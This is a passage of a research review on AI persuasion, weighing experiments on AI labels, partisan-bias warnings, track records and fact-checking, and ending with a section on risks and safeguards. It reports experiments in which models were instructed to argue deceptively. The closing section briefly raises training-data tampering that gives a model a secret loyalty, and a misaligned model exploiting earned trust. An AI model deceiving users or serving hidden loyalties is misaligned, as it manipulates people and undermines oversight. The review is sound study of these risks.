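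The next question is how large an expert advantage Boissin and colleagues could have missed. They do not print an interval for the label, but another figure from the same analysis allows a rough estimate. The difference between the two kinds of belief was 5.11 points, with an interval from 2.75 to 7.48, or a margin of about 2.4 points either way. If the AI and expert groups were of similar size, the margin for the label should be about the same. The *p*-value for the label was above 0.25, which puts the measured difference within about 1.4 points of zero. Adding the margin gives

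1.4 + 2.4 = 3.8 points.

So the data could fit an expert advantage or disadvantage of nearly 4 points. The conversations reduced confidence by about 8 points on average, so a 3-point advantage would be large relative to that and could still have gone undetected.

A further analysis by Boissin and colleagues provides reasonable evidence against a large effect of the label. It favoured a model without the label or the writing style over one with both, by a factor of more than 500,000, but the evidence about the label is much weaker than that figure implies. The larger model had six extra terms, because it also included every interaction between the label, the style and the kind of belief. Spread evenly across those terms, the factor is about 9 per term.

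The two studies are therefore compatible. Neither result is surprising if the expert label adds 2 or 3 points to what the same model achieves as a chatbot.

### A human who is not an expert

A later experiment is harder to reconcile with Boissin and colleagues' result. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine who also believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Claude Sonnet 4 debated the theory with two groups. One group knew it was an AI, while the other thought they were debating a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. A third group chatted with the model about the fire service. The researchers analysed the answers of 554 people in all.

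Belief fell by 7 points with the AI label and by about 13 with the human labels, a gap of 5.88 points with an interval from 2.58 to 9.17. It made no difference which of the three occupations people heard about. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better, reasoning that people feel less judged by a machine and have less reason to save face.

None of these occupations implies medical knowledge, so perceived competence is an unlikely explanation. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI and less of a threat to their freedom to decide. Ballot and colleagues suggest that neutrality accounts for much of the gap. But participants gave these ratings after the debate, and being persuaded may have made them see their partner as fairer.

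Removing suspicious participants may also have enlarged the gap. The researchers excluded 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that their partner was human, which left about 180. They excluded nobody from the AI-label group for this reason, since that label was true. If the doubters were also harder to persuade, excluding them made the human label look more persuasive than it was. In the extreme case, where none of the 87 changed their minds, keeping them would have cut the average fall in the human group from about 13 points to under 9, and the gap between the labels to less than 2. The researchers found no difference between the doubters and the rest in age, education or initial belief, but they did not measure how sceptical people were in general.

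Taken at face value, the gap is at least 4.5 points larger than the one Boissin and colleagues found, slightly more than chance would usually produce. Ballot and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have come to think less of chatbots between the two experiments, as they met more errors and read more bad news about AI. People may also particularly want a human when the subject is health.

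The second explanation doesn't fit easily with Petty and Cacioppo's theory, in which the source matters least to people with a personal stake. Ballot and colleagues reply that someone who cares about getting the answer right may treat the speaker's identity as evidence. A patient who asks who paid for a drug trial, for example, is using information about the source to think the question through. The size of a label's effect doesn't show whether people use the label as a shortcut or as evidence.

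### AI labels on written messages

Other label experiments used written messages, which cannot change in response to the reader's replies. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that the message came from "an expert AI model", told others that it came from a human policy expert, and named no author to the rest.

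The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The increase was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label (interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger). It differed by 0.11 points between the AI label and no label (−1.73 to 1.96). The AI label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

These intervals allow a firmer conclusion than the other null results. An AI label could have reduced the message's 10-point effect by at most about 3 points relative to a human expert label, and by less than 2 relative to no label. The researchers had also chosen policies on which few people have settled views, which should have made it easier for a label to matter. Of the five personal characteristics they examined, only age made a difference. Older people responded less well to the AI label than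 to the human one.

Both the AI and human labels claimed expertise, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of expertise itself. It does provide a little evidence about the problem with the COVID-19 experiment. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded participants who had not believed the label, mostly from the human group, the human advantage grew from 1.04 points to 1.82. That could mean the label works better on those who believe it, or that people who believe such labels are easier to persuade.

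*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in which a misleading article influenced readers' reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. Warning readers beforehand lowered their general trust in AI text but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, while correcting its claims did.

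Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, had 118 students answer multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects and then revise their answers after advice from a GPT model. The students gave the advice about the same weight whether it was labelled as coming from an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert". This is weak support for the view that persuasion depends on the message, because neither adding a written justification nor the advice being correct made a significant difference.

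### Telling people the AI is on the other side

The labels so far were neutral or flattering. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a hostile one. Each of the 2,144 American participants held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. GPT-4.1 argued against the participant's view for three rounds.

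Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that AI models can be biased, but not in which direction. The third group read that the model's training data leaned towards sources favourable to the party they opposed. The fourth read the same warning along with details about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever belonged to the party they opposed.

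On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points among people shown a blank screen, 0.93 among those shown the short partisan warning and 0.86 among those shown the long one. The long warning reduced this change by 28 percent (interval 16 to 40) and the short one by 23 percent (9 to 35). The photograph and the details about Altman seem to have added little. Stating the direction of the bias mattered more, since both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general remark about bias did. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken view, 34 percent of those shown the blank screen abandoned it, compared with 22 percent of those shown the long warning.

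Because all four groups talked to the persuading model, the 1.20 points include any change that came just from answering the question twice. If that change was 0.20 points, the long warning removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00, or 34 percent. The 28 percent figure is therefore more likely to understate than overstate how much the warning reduced persuasion.

People who saw the warning wrote more to the AI and were more argumentative, rather than ignoring it. If the warning were only a simple cue, it should have saved them the trouble of thinking. Content and source were no longer separate by the second round, because belief about the source had changed what people did with the arguments. It had probably also changed the arguments themselves, since a model's replies depend on what people write to it.

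The warning questioned the model's impartiality rather than its knowledge of economics, and source credibility depends on both. A listener may be more guarded with a lobbyist because the lobbyist seems highly competent. This may be why a hostile label had a clear effect when the difference between the "expert" and "AI" labels was so hard to detect.

Merely knowing that an AI intends to persuade seems to matter less. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) told some conspiracy believers in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to others as a debate. Neither step substantially weakened the effect, whereas stopping the AI from using facts did. However, the planned group sizes were only large enough to detect a halving of the effect, and these two groups, with 132 and 131 people, were slightly smaller than planned. A loss of a quarter,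 like the one from the partisan warning, could easily have gone unnoticed.

### When people argue back less

In studies described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people argued less and changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI. Participants discussed everyday matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that argued for the opposite of their initial view. Tomaino and a colleague told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a fellow participant.

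Tomaino's explanation is that people resist an AI's arguments less when they see no point in trying to change its mind. Someone who disagrees with a friend usually wants to win the friend over, and in doing so rehearses her own case. She doesn't rehearse it if she sees no point in convincing a machine. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many said that it could not truly hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance.

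In this account, the AI persuades more because people think it is stubborn or has no views to change, not because they think it is competent. An advantage for the AI label therefore doesn't necessarily show that people admire AI.

Lu, Tormala and Duhachek reported that people were more open to opposing views when an AI presented them, though being open to a view falls short of adopting it. Ballot and colleagues predicted from experiments of this kind that an AI label would help change COVID-19 beliefs, but the label had the opposite effect in their experiment. Participants argued back slightly more against the AI, but the difference was not clear.

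The topics may explain the contradiction. Few people care much about the best time to exercise, so they can let an argument go unchallenged if winning it seems pointless. People who distrust a vaccine and partisans who have just read that the AI works for the other side have beliefs to defend. If so, the AI label lowers resistance where it was already weak. Nobody has tested that directly, for instance by using the same labels on trivial and important questions in one experiment.

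### Ratings of advice and arguments

Other experiments measured how people judged a message, not whether it changed their beliefs. People usually judged it more favorably when it was attributed to a human than to an AI.

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg showed 1,502 American adults exchanges in which a fictional patient asked for advice about cholesterol, chest pain or freezing eggs. The advice came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Participants found the human nurse's advice more credible than the same advice from either AI. But whether the advice sounded intuitive mattered about as much as the source, and sometimes more. The average can also hide opposite reactions, since people who were sceptical of medicine thought the AI nurse was more competent, and the human nurse less competent, than other participants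 did.

Karabelnicoff and Madsen, in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, recruited 308 office workers and analysed the answers of 232. Participants read emails in which one employee advised another, and estimated how likely the recipient was to follow the advice, on a scale from 0 to 100. Humans wrote all the emails, but half the participants saw them with "(Edited by ChatGPT)" in the sign-off. The note lowered the estimates by 7 points. Describing the sender as knowledgeable and helpful raised them by 21 points, and a strong argument raised them by 19.

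This experiment avoids a problem with the one by Petty and colleagues, in which the arguments varied far more widely than the speakers. Karabelnicoff and Madsen first checked that people rated the reliable senders and strong arguments above 70 out of 100, and the unreliable senders and weak arguments below 30. Sender reliability and argument strength therefore varied about equally, and they had nearly the same influence. A strong argument from a reliable sender gained more than the two separate effects added together. The note about ChatGPT did not change how much weight people gave to the sender's reliability or the argument's strength. But participants were guessing what a fictional colleague would do, and someone who doesn't mind ChatGPT may still expect other people to mind it.

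In the third study, *Label Over Logic?*, 505 people rated the logic of news comments on a 5-point scale. Comments that contained a fallacy averaged about 3.4 when the label named a human author, with or without AI help, and between 2.4 and 2.6 when it named an AI, with or without human help, or when there was no label. Sound comments received similar ratings under every label. Since unlabelled fallacious comments were rated no better than those labelled as an AI's, the human label seems to have made readers more lenient, rather than the AI label making them harsher. People in the two human-label groups also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they checked less carefully.

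These results don't show what people came to believe, because someone can call a source biased and still accept some of what it says. In the misinformation experiments, the warning lowered trust in AI text without clearly reducing the article's influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured both outcomes in the same people. The long warning lowered ratings of the AI's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations but raised belief in the misconception after the conversation by only 0.22, so the ratings alone would have overstated the warning's effect.

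### The experiments side by side

The first nine rows show changes in people's own beliefs, answers or reasoning, and the last three show judgements about a message or its effect on someone else.

| Study | What stayed the same | Labels | People | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel | ChatGPT-4o in conversation | ChatGPT, expert, fellow respondent | 1,690 | Certainty in a false belief | Only the expert beat the fellow respondent |
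| Boissin and colleagues | GPT-4o in conversation | AI, expert | 955 | Confidence in an unsupported belief | No significant difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 in conversation | AI, human without expertise | 554, with controls | Confidence in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory | Human label 5.9 points better |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Written policy message | Expert AI, policy expert, none | 1,601 | Support for a policy | No significant difference |
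| *Countering AI-generated misinformation* | Misleading article | AI, human | 1,223 | Readers' reasoning | Influence under both labels |
| Zhang | Advice from a GPT model | AI chatbot, expert | 118 | Revised quiz answers | No significant difference |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | GPT-4.1 in conversation | No warning, general bias, bias towards the other party | 2,144 | Agreement with a misconception | Long partisan warning removed 28% of the change |
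| Costello and colleagues | GPT-4 in conversation | Neutral AI, AI that aims to persuade, debate opponent | 596 in these groups | Confidence in a conspiracy theory | No substantial loss |
| Tomaino | Language model in conversation | AI, fellow participant | Several studies | Everyday opinions | AI label better |
| Landrum and colleagues | Written health advice | Nurse, AI nurse, ChatGPT | 1,502 | Credibility of the advice | Nurse rated highest |
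| Karabelnicoff and Madsen | Workplace emails | "Edited by ChatGPT", no note | 232 | Guess about a colleague | Note cost 7 points |
| *Label Over Logic?* | News comments | Human, AI, two mixtures, none | 505 | Rated logic | Fallacies seemed more logical from humans |

In the belief experiments, a plain AI label has no consistent effect. It was less persuasive than a human label in one experiment and more persuasive in another set of experiments, and most of the rest found no clear difference. The evidence that an expert label helps comes mainly from one study, and its advantage over an AI label is probably a few points at most. The partisan warning has the best evidence of any label, from a large sample and an interval well away from zero, but most of the AI's effect remained despite the warning. In a single conversation, the label usually affects persuasion less than the message does.

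### A label and an earned record

This is good evidence that today's chatbots don't persuade strangers mainly through the reputation of AI. It is much weaker evidence about regular users, whose trust is based on a year of advice they could check.

The word "expert" might suggest someone who is right nine times in ten or merely someone with a degree, and the listener has no past answers to show which. After a few minutes of detailed replies, people also have their own impression of how well informed their partner is, so the label is not their only evidence.

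The label "ChatGPT" is slightly different because many participants had used it before. One person might remember that it found a mistake in her tax return, and another that it invented a legal case. If the label made a message more persuasive to the first and less persuasive to the second, the average could show no effect even though past experience mattered to both. Some of the experiments checked for this. Experience with AI did not change the effect of the labels in the study by Gallegos and colleagues, and trust in AI did not change the effect of the warnings in the one by DiGiuseppe and Robison. These results make a large hidden effect less likely, but comparisons between subgroups are much less precise than comparisons between whole groups, and a general opinion of AI is a poor measure of what one person has learned about one assistant.

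The partisan warning may affect regular users differently from newcomers. After a year of good advice, a user who reads that her chatbot favours the other side might dismiss the warning, or she might wonder what else the chatbot had slanted. Researchers could test this by recruiting new and long-standing users of the same assistant and randomly giving half of each group the warning before the assistant argues for a policy. They could not randomly assign length of use, but they could measure whether the warning reduced persuasion less among long-standing users.

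## Does a persuader that has been right before gain belief for its next claim?

In the experiments below, people see how often an adviser is right, not just a label, before deciding whether to believe its next claim. A good track record makes an AI more persuasive, but apparently only when people learn from another source, such as an answer key, that the AI was right. Without that feedback, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded people about as well as one that had always been right.

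The regular user had this kind of feedback on her tax return and her boiler. She won't get it on the congestion charge, so any trust she has in the AI there has to come from other subjects.

### Measuring how far people follow advice

Researchers who study advice often ask people for a number, show them an adviser's number and let them revise their own. The weight of advice is the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance available:

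weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a woman guesses that a picture contains 160 dots. An AI says 240, and she changes her guess to 180. She has moved 20 of the 80 dots between her guess and the AI's, so the weight she gives its advice is 0.25. She then watches the AI come very close on ten more pictures. On the next one she again guesses 160 and the AI again says 240, but she changes her guess to 220. The weight is now 60/80, or 0.75. If nothing else has changed, the AI's record has raised the weight by 0.5.

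A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. The measure doesn't show whether following the advice was wise, and it can't be calculated when the advice matches her first guess. It is also hard to use for political persuasion, because a chatbot that argues for a policy seldom recommends a number. Most of the experiments below used questions with two possible answers and counted how often people's final answers matched the adviser's.

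### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, summarize two older findings that seem to conflict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported what they called algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms human forecasters. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's advice because they consider it competent or objective.

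Whether people are influenced more by an AI or a human depends on the task. *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (Hedrih, 2023) describes two experiments by Paolo Riva and colleagues. When 177 people estimated the number of dots in a picture, they moved towards the supposed AI's estimate more often than towards the supposed human's. When 102 people judged which of two concepts suited an ambiguous picture, the human's suggestion had more influence. The congestion charge involves both kinds of judgement, since its effect on traffic is a matter of fact and its fairness is not.

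Neither experiment gave people a track record to judge by. Later studies suggest that the same person can show both appreciation and aversion, trusting an AI at first and trusting it less after seeing it fail.

### The same results from an AI, a person and dice

Herold and colleagues tested the effect of a track record without any argument. They recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 810, after excluding the fastest and slowest. Each participant saw 24 histories of eight successes and failures, and decided after each one whether to count on the next outcome being a success. Three groups saw the same histories, but the researchers told one group that they showed an AI's predictions of share prices, another that they showed a person's, and the third that they came from rolls of dice.

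People were much more likely to count on another success after five or six successes than after two or three. The difference was 61 percentage points for the human forecaster, 56 for the AI and 30 for the dice. The gap between the human and the AI is uncertain, because it was statistically significant in a regression using every decision but not in a simpler comparison of each person's average.

A record alone can therefore have a large influence, even when it is weak evidence of skill. Someone who predicted share prices by tossing a coin would get at least five out of eight right 36 percent of the time. These percentages are not comparable with the persuasive effects in earlier sections, though, because they describe yes-or-no decisions, and a small change in belief can be enough to turn a "no" into a "yes".

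Participants then chose whether an AI or a human would supply the predictions for a final round. About 82 percent of those who had seen only dice chose the AI, as did about 82 percent of those who had seen a human's results, but only 57 percent of those who had seen an AI's results did. The histories contained as many failures as successes overall, so seeing a mediocre record seems to have made the AI less attractive. This resembles algorithm aversion, although some people may have wanted to try the other source.

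### Five conversations with a good or bad adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI's track record together with conversation. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each.

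In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the student answered again and learned the correct answer. In the fifth, the model argued against every student's original answer.

The model's record affected how often students adopted its answer. In the fifth conversation, 95 percent did so if the model had always been right, 80 percent if it had been right half the time, and 61 percent if it had always been wrong.

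Students quickly lost trust in the models that were often wrong. In conversations where the model disagreed with the student, the always-wrong model's success rate dropped from 56 percent in the first conversation to 35 percent in the fourth, and the half-right model's rate dropped from 77 to 54 percent. Both rates fell by 7 or 8 points per conversation, while the always-right model's rate rose from 80 to 95 percent.

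Even so, 61 percent of students followed a model that had just been wrong four times out of four, and students rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Some of this is because the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance. But when a question has two possible answers and an adviser is consistently wrong, its advice is a reason to choose the other answer. The most likely reason students accepted the model's answer is that its arguments sounded good, which supports the content view.

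Students also could not tell whether the model kept failing by honest mistake or because someone had instructed it to mislead them. They considered the two about equally likely, but the researchers had in fact instructed it to mislead them. People who mistake a lie for an error will probably keep trusting the adviser more than they should.

### What happens without feedback

Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. In the fifth conversation, the model persuaded 90 percent of students if it had always been right, 88 percent if it had been right half the time and 89 percent if it had always been wrong. Its success rate did not change systematically from one conversation to the next.

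The students noticed some falsehoods early on, resisting false answers more than true ones when they discussed questions they felt sure about. But they did not then distrust the model on other questions. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

This limits what an AI can gain or lose by arguing about politics. A false claim about a congestion charge may never damage the chatbot's record, because most users will never find out it was false.

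### A record with and without an argument

The third experiment comes closest to comparing message content with track record directly. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. Some students had conversations with the model, while others saw only a line stating its answer, with no reasons. The final question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always recommended the wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of students who adopted it:

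| | Model always wrong before | Model always right before |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer, with feedback | 6 | 25 |
| Conversation, with feedback | 21 | 67 |
| Bare answer, no feedback | 16 | 19 |
| Conversation, no feedback | 48 | 38 |

Among students who received feedback, a good record raised the model's success rate by 19 points when it gave only an answer and by 46 points when it held a conversation. Conversation raised the rate by 15 points for a model with a bad record and by 42 points for one with a good record. Compared with a bad record and only an answer, a good record and conversation together raised the rate by 61 points, and neither alone produced most of that increase.

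The good record multiplied the bare answer's odds of success by about 5 and the conversation's by about 8. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance, so the results fit the Bayesian model described earlier, in which the effects of record and argument multiply. The results also depend on an extreme contrast between a perfect adviser and a hopeless one. Two commercial chatbots would differ much less, and so would the effects of their records.

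After a perfect record, the model moved students' confidence further in this experiment than in the first, but by a smaller share of the distance available. If a move from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other counts as 100 points, the shift was 61 points here and 48 in the first experiment. These students had started out 95 percent confident in their own answer, which left about 97 points to cover, whereas students in the first experiment had started at about 21 percent, which left about 60. The confident students therefore covered roughly 63 percent of the distance and the unsure ones 79 percent.

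### Can an AI gain trust, or only lose it?

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. This fits the results for the questions that students were unsure about. If a model with no known record already persuades nine out of ten people, a good record could persuade few more.

The third experiment suggests that a good record can help a model persuade people who hold a firm opinion. The always-right model persuaded 67 percent of students who knew its record and 38 percent of those who had no feedback. With around 50 students in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Part of the gap may come from lower self-confidence rather than trust in the model, because students also learned from the feedback that two of their most confident answers were wrong.

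A fourth experiment gives weaker evidence for the same effect. Jones and colleagues compared first conversations with final ones that were equally likely to involve a true answer, and found that a perfect record raised the AI's success rate from 74 to 90 percent. The increase was no longer statistically significant when they used a broader comparison group.

If the same is true of political opinions, the year of good advice the regular user got from the chatbot would matter most if she already opposed the congestion charge. If she had no firm view, the chatbot might have persuaded her on the first day she used it.

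### Why a good record did not help human advisers

The fourth experiment also compared AI with people by pairing each of 263 decision-makers from the United States with either GPT-5 or another participant. Everyone received feedback. The instructions called both "an advisor", although 94 percent of those who talked to GPT-5 recognized it as an AI. GPT-5 won 90 percent of the final conversations after a perfect record and 55 percent after being right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

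Herold and colleagues' participants gave a human's past successes at least as much weight as an AI's, which appears to contradict this result. The difference may be because those participants saw only the results, while the participants here also read the adviser's reasons. Human advisers made false statements in 35 percent of the conversations in which they argued for the correct answer, compared with 5 percent for GPT-5. One claimed that helium made a balloon "defy gravity". When an adviser reaches the right answer with an argument like that, participants may think the adviser was lucky.

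The participants' ratings support this explanation, because participants recognized that human advisers with perfect records had seldom been wrong but did not consider them more reliable. If this explanation is right, bad arguments can prevent a persuader from benefiting from a good record. Jones and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people expect machines to behave more consistently than humans and therefore give more weight to machines' past results.

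### A quiz with money at stake

Jones and colleagues did not pay people for correct answers, so their participants may have had little reason to be careful. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers to ten questions and paid human persuaders when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. The main experiment included 1,242 people. Of the quiz takers, 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 354 chatted with a human and 180 worked alone. On each question, chance determined whether the persuader had to argue for the right or wrong answer.

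Quiz takers chose the answer Claude promoted 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for human persuaders. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when arguing for the right answer and 10.3 points when arguing for the wrong one, though quiz takers still chose the wrong answer Claude promoted less than half the time.

People who worked alone answered 70 percent of the questions correctly. Truthful persuasion raised accuracy to 82 percent with Claude and 78 percent with a human, while deceptive persuasion lowered it to 55 percent with Claude and 62 percent with a human. Averaged over both kinds of persuasion, Claude's partners did slightly worse than people who worked alone.

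In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall advantage over the human persuaders from the main experiment, although it was better at deceiving people. Claude's lead may therefore not apply to AI in general, which is consistent with the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues.

Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on. It started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about 1 point per question, so by the tenth question its lead was around 4 points. The human persuaders' influence did not change. Claude's decline was clear only when it argued for wrong answers.

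Liu and colleagues examined what happened after a quiz taker had probably noticed a persuader's falsehood, meaning that she stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. Agreement with Claude then fell from 72.6 to 60.5 percent, while agreement with human persuaders barely changed. If the fall occurred because people who notice falsehoods are harder to persuade in general, agreement with humans should have fallen too.

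The decline was much slower than the 7 or 8 points per conversation that Jones and colleagues saw when students received feedback. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Liu and colleagues also counted questions on which the quiz taker would have agreed with the persuader anyway. It is also puzzling that the quiz takers showed any decline, since the students without feedback showed none. Having money at stake may have made the quiz takers more alert. They may also have tired of Claude's style, which another AI model rated as more repetitive than the humans'.

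### Sounding certain

Liu and colleagues also examined whether Claude won people over by sounding certain. They counted words that express the highest degree, such as "absolutely" and "completely". Claude used these words more than the human persuaders did, and persuaders who used them more tended to win more agreement. In the researchers' analysis, they account for about 1.5 points of Claude's lead, or roughly a fifth. Claude also used fewer hedges such as "maybe", but that did not help explain its lead.

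This is suggestive evidence at best. Nobody randomly assigned the wording, and Claude's messages differed from the humans' in other ways, such as length, averaging 70 words per chat compared with 14. DeepSeek used even more of these words than Claude and was less persuasive. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments also succeeded without this style.

Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which confident speakers seemed more credible at first but lost that advantage when their claims turned out to be false. A chatbot that sounds certain about everything might therefore persuade more first-time users but lose more trust among users who check its answers.

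### Trust earned over months

In all these experiments, people learned about an adviser in a single sitting. Students in the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues had four earlier answers by which to judge the adviser, while a regular user may have hundreds. The follow-ups by Hackenburg and colleagues did not involve regular use. There seem to be no experiments that give people an assistant for weeks or months and then measure its influence on a contested opinion. Jones and colleagues warn that such long use could have substantially different effects from those they found.

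It is also unclear how far trust in an AI carries over from one field to another. The students carried it across subjects ranging from physics to general knowledge, but every question had a correct answer. The players in Brand and colleagues' quiz were more cautious, but they could copy only humans. Neither result shows whether a chatbot's skill with tax returns makes it more convincing about road pricing.

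An experiment could test both long use and transfer. Researchers would recruit people who do not yet use an AI assistant regularly and give each one an assistant for three months, to help with household questions that have checkable answers. The assistant would be right 95 percent of the time for half of the participants and 75 percent for the rest. It would be equally friendly and quick for everyone, so likeability would not vary with accuracy. An app would show the verified answer soon after each question, before anyone could act on a mistake.

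In the final week, the assistant would discuss a congestion charge in a foreign city. It would make a false claim that participants could not check, for example that an unpublished survey found that most local shopkeepers favoured the charge. Half of each group would hear a weak argument for the claim, and half a strong one. Everyone would rate their belief in the claim and their support for the charge before and after the discussion. For each kind of assistant, a control group would discuss a neutral topic instead.

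If persuasion depends mainly on the argument, the strong argument should persuade more people than the weak one, and the two assistants should do about equally well with the same argument. If it depends mainly on the assistant's record, the accurate assistant should persuade more people with the weak argument than the inaccurate one does with the strong argument. If a good record and a strong argument make each other more effective, the accurate assistant's advantage should be larger with the strong argument than with the weak one.

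Participants would also hear a false claim that they couldn't check about a household matter, such as how often a certain boiler part fails. The two topics would appear in random order. If the accurate assistant were more persuasive about boilers but not about the congestion charge, people's trust would be limited to the field where the assistant had earned it.

People with the less accurate assistant would be more likely to stop using it, and those who remained might be unusually trusting. The researchers should therefore invite everyone who began the study to the final conversation, including those who quit, and pay them enough to come.

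If opinions varied as much as they did in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 330 people per group would be enough to detect a 4-point difference between the two assistants making the same argument. Testing whether that difference changed by 4 points with the strength of the argument would take about 660 per group, or about 2,600 people in the four persuasion groups.

Participants would have to agree in advance that the assistant might tell them something false, as they did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, and the researchers would have to correct every false claim afterwards. The warning could make participants more suspicious than ordinary users, and the experiment would then underestimate how readily people believe false claims from an assistant they trust.

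## What each answer implies for the risks and the safeguards

Nobody has run a three-month experiment of this kind, so governments and developers must choose safeguards without knowing how much of an AI's influence comes from its arguments, its record or its reach. Who gains power depends on the source of that influence, and a safeguard against one source may do nothing about another.

### Who gains power

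If persuasion depends mostly on the message, anyone with a capable model gains persuasive power. Good persuaders used to be scarce, and a campaign had to find and pay them. In their first two 2026 studies, Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of how persuasive individual humans were, and none exceeded the AI's average. They conclude that campaigns could replace professional persuaders with AI in text conversations, and that small charities and activists could compete better with richer rivals. For example, a residents' group with no budget could argue about the congestion charge as well as the city's transport department.

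Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so this power is hard to take back. *Artificial Influence: An Analysis Of AI-Driven Persuasion* (2023), a theoretical paper unrelated to Goel's experiment, estimated that anyone could rent the hardware to run an open model the size of GPT-3 for less than $20 an hour. It also warned that banning companies from using persuasive AI might leave it to states and criminals.

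Developers of the best closed models would still have some power of their own. If both sides of a campaign depend on the same model, its developer can favor one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to it.

If persuasion depends mostly on the persuader's track record, influence will concentrate in the few assistants people rely on, because a rival can quickly copy a good argument but not a year of correct advice. Governments are already adopting these systems. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* notes that in January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network.

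Whoever controls a trusted assistant could then use its track record to persuade people. That might be the developer, an advertiser who pays for recommendations, or a foreign state that has tampered with the training data to give the model a secret loyalty. A misaligned model might also use its track record to pursue its own goals.

Relying on one assistant is risky even if nobody abuses it. Suppose 1,000 mayors each consult a different adviser about congestion charges, and each adviser independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. About 50 mayors will get bad advice, and the other 950 can point out the mistake. If all of them consult the same AI, which has the same 5 percent chance of being wrong and gives everyone the same answer, there is a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 get bad advice.

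If reach matters most, platforms and people who can buy attention hold the power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each viewer. A message that moves a million people by 2 points has ten times the total effect of one that moves 20,000 people by 10 points.

A popular assistant has all three advantages of a capable model, a track record and an audience of millions, so the large AI developers gain power whichever answer is right. The answers differ more on who else would gain power.

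### Testing the safeguards

Few of the safeguards below have been tested directly, so most of this table is a prediction based on evidence about how AI persuades.

| Safeguard | If content matters most | If the record matters most | If reach matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | Little effect | Little effect on regular users, who already know | Might reduce replies |
| Fact-checking | More accurate persuasion, only slightly weaker | Lets people see a bad record | Corrections need an audience too |
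| Limits on message length and speed | Removes part of the effect | Little effect | Little effect unless it also limits how many people the AI contacts |
| Identity checks | Little effect | Stops borrowed credentials but not earned trust | Makes fake accounts more expensive |
| Published accuracy record | Little effect | Corrects misplaced trust but can also create it | Helps if platforms display it |
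| Independent second opinion | Supplies missing counterarguments | Checks the trusted assistant | Helps only if people see it |

Labelling messages as AI-generated has made little difference in most experiments. The warning that the AI favoured the other party worked better, which suggests that a useful label would name who is paying for a message and what they want. A campaign chatbot could open by stating that it is funded by opponents of the congestion charge.

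Fact-checking may reduce persuasion less than people hope. Suppose a chatbot makes 37 claims and 8 of them are false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive in the 2026 experiments, so replacing the false claims with true ones would leave the effect about the same. Deleting them would probably reduce it by less than 1.4 points, because extra claims add little once there are so many. Listeners would still be better off, since they would have changed their minds because of true claims.

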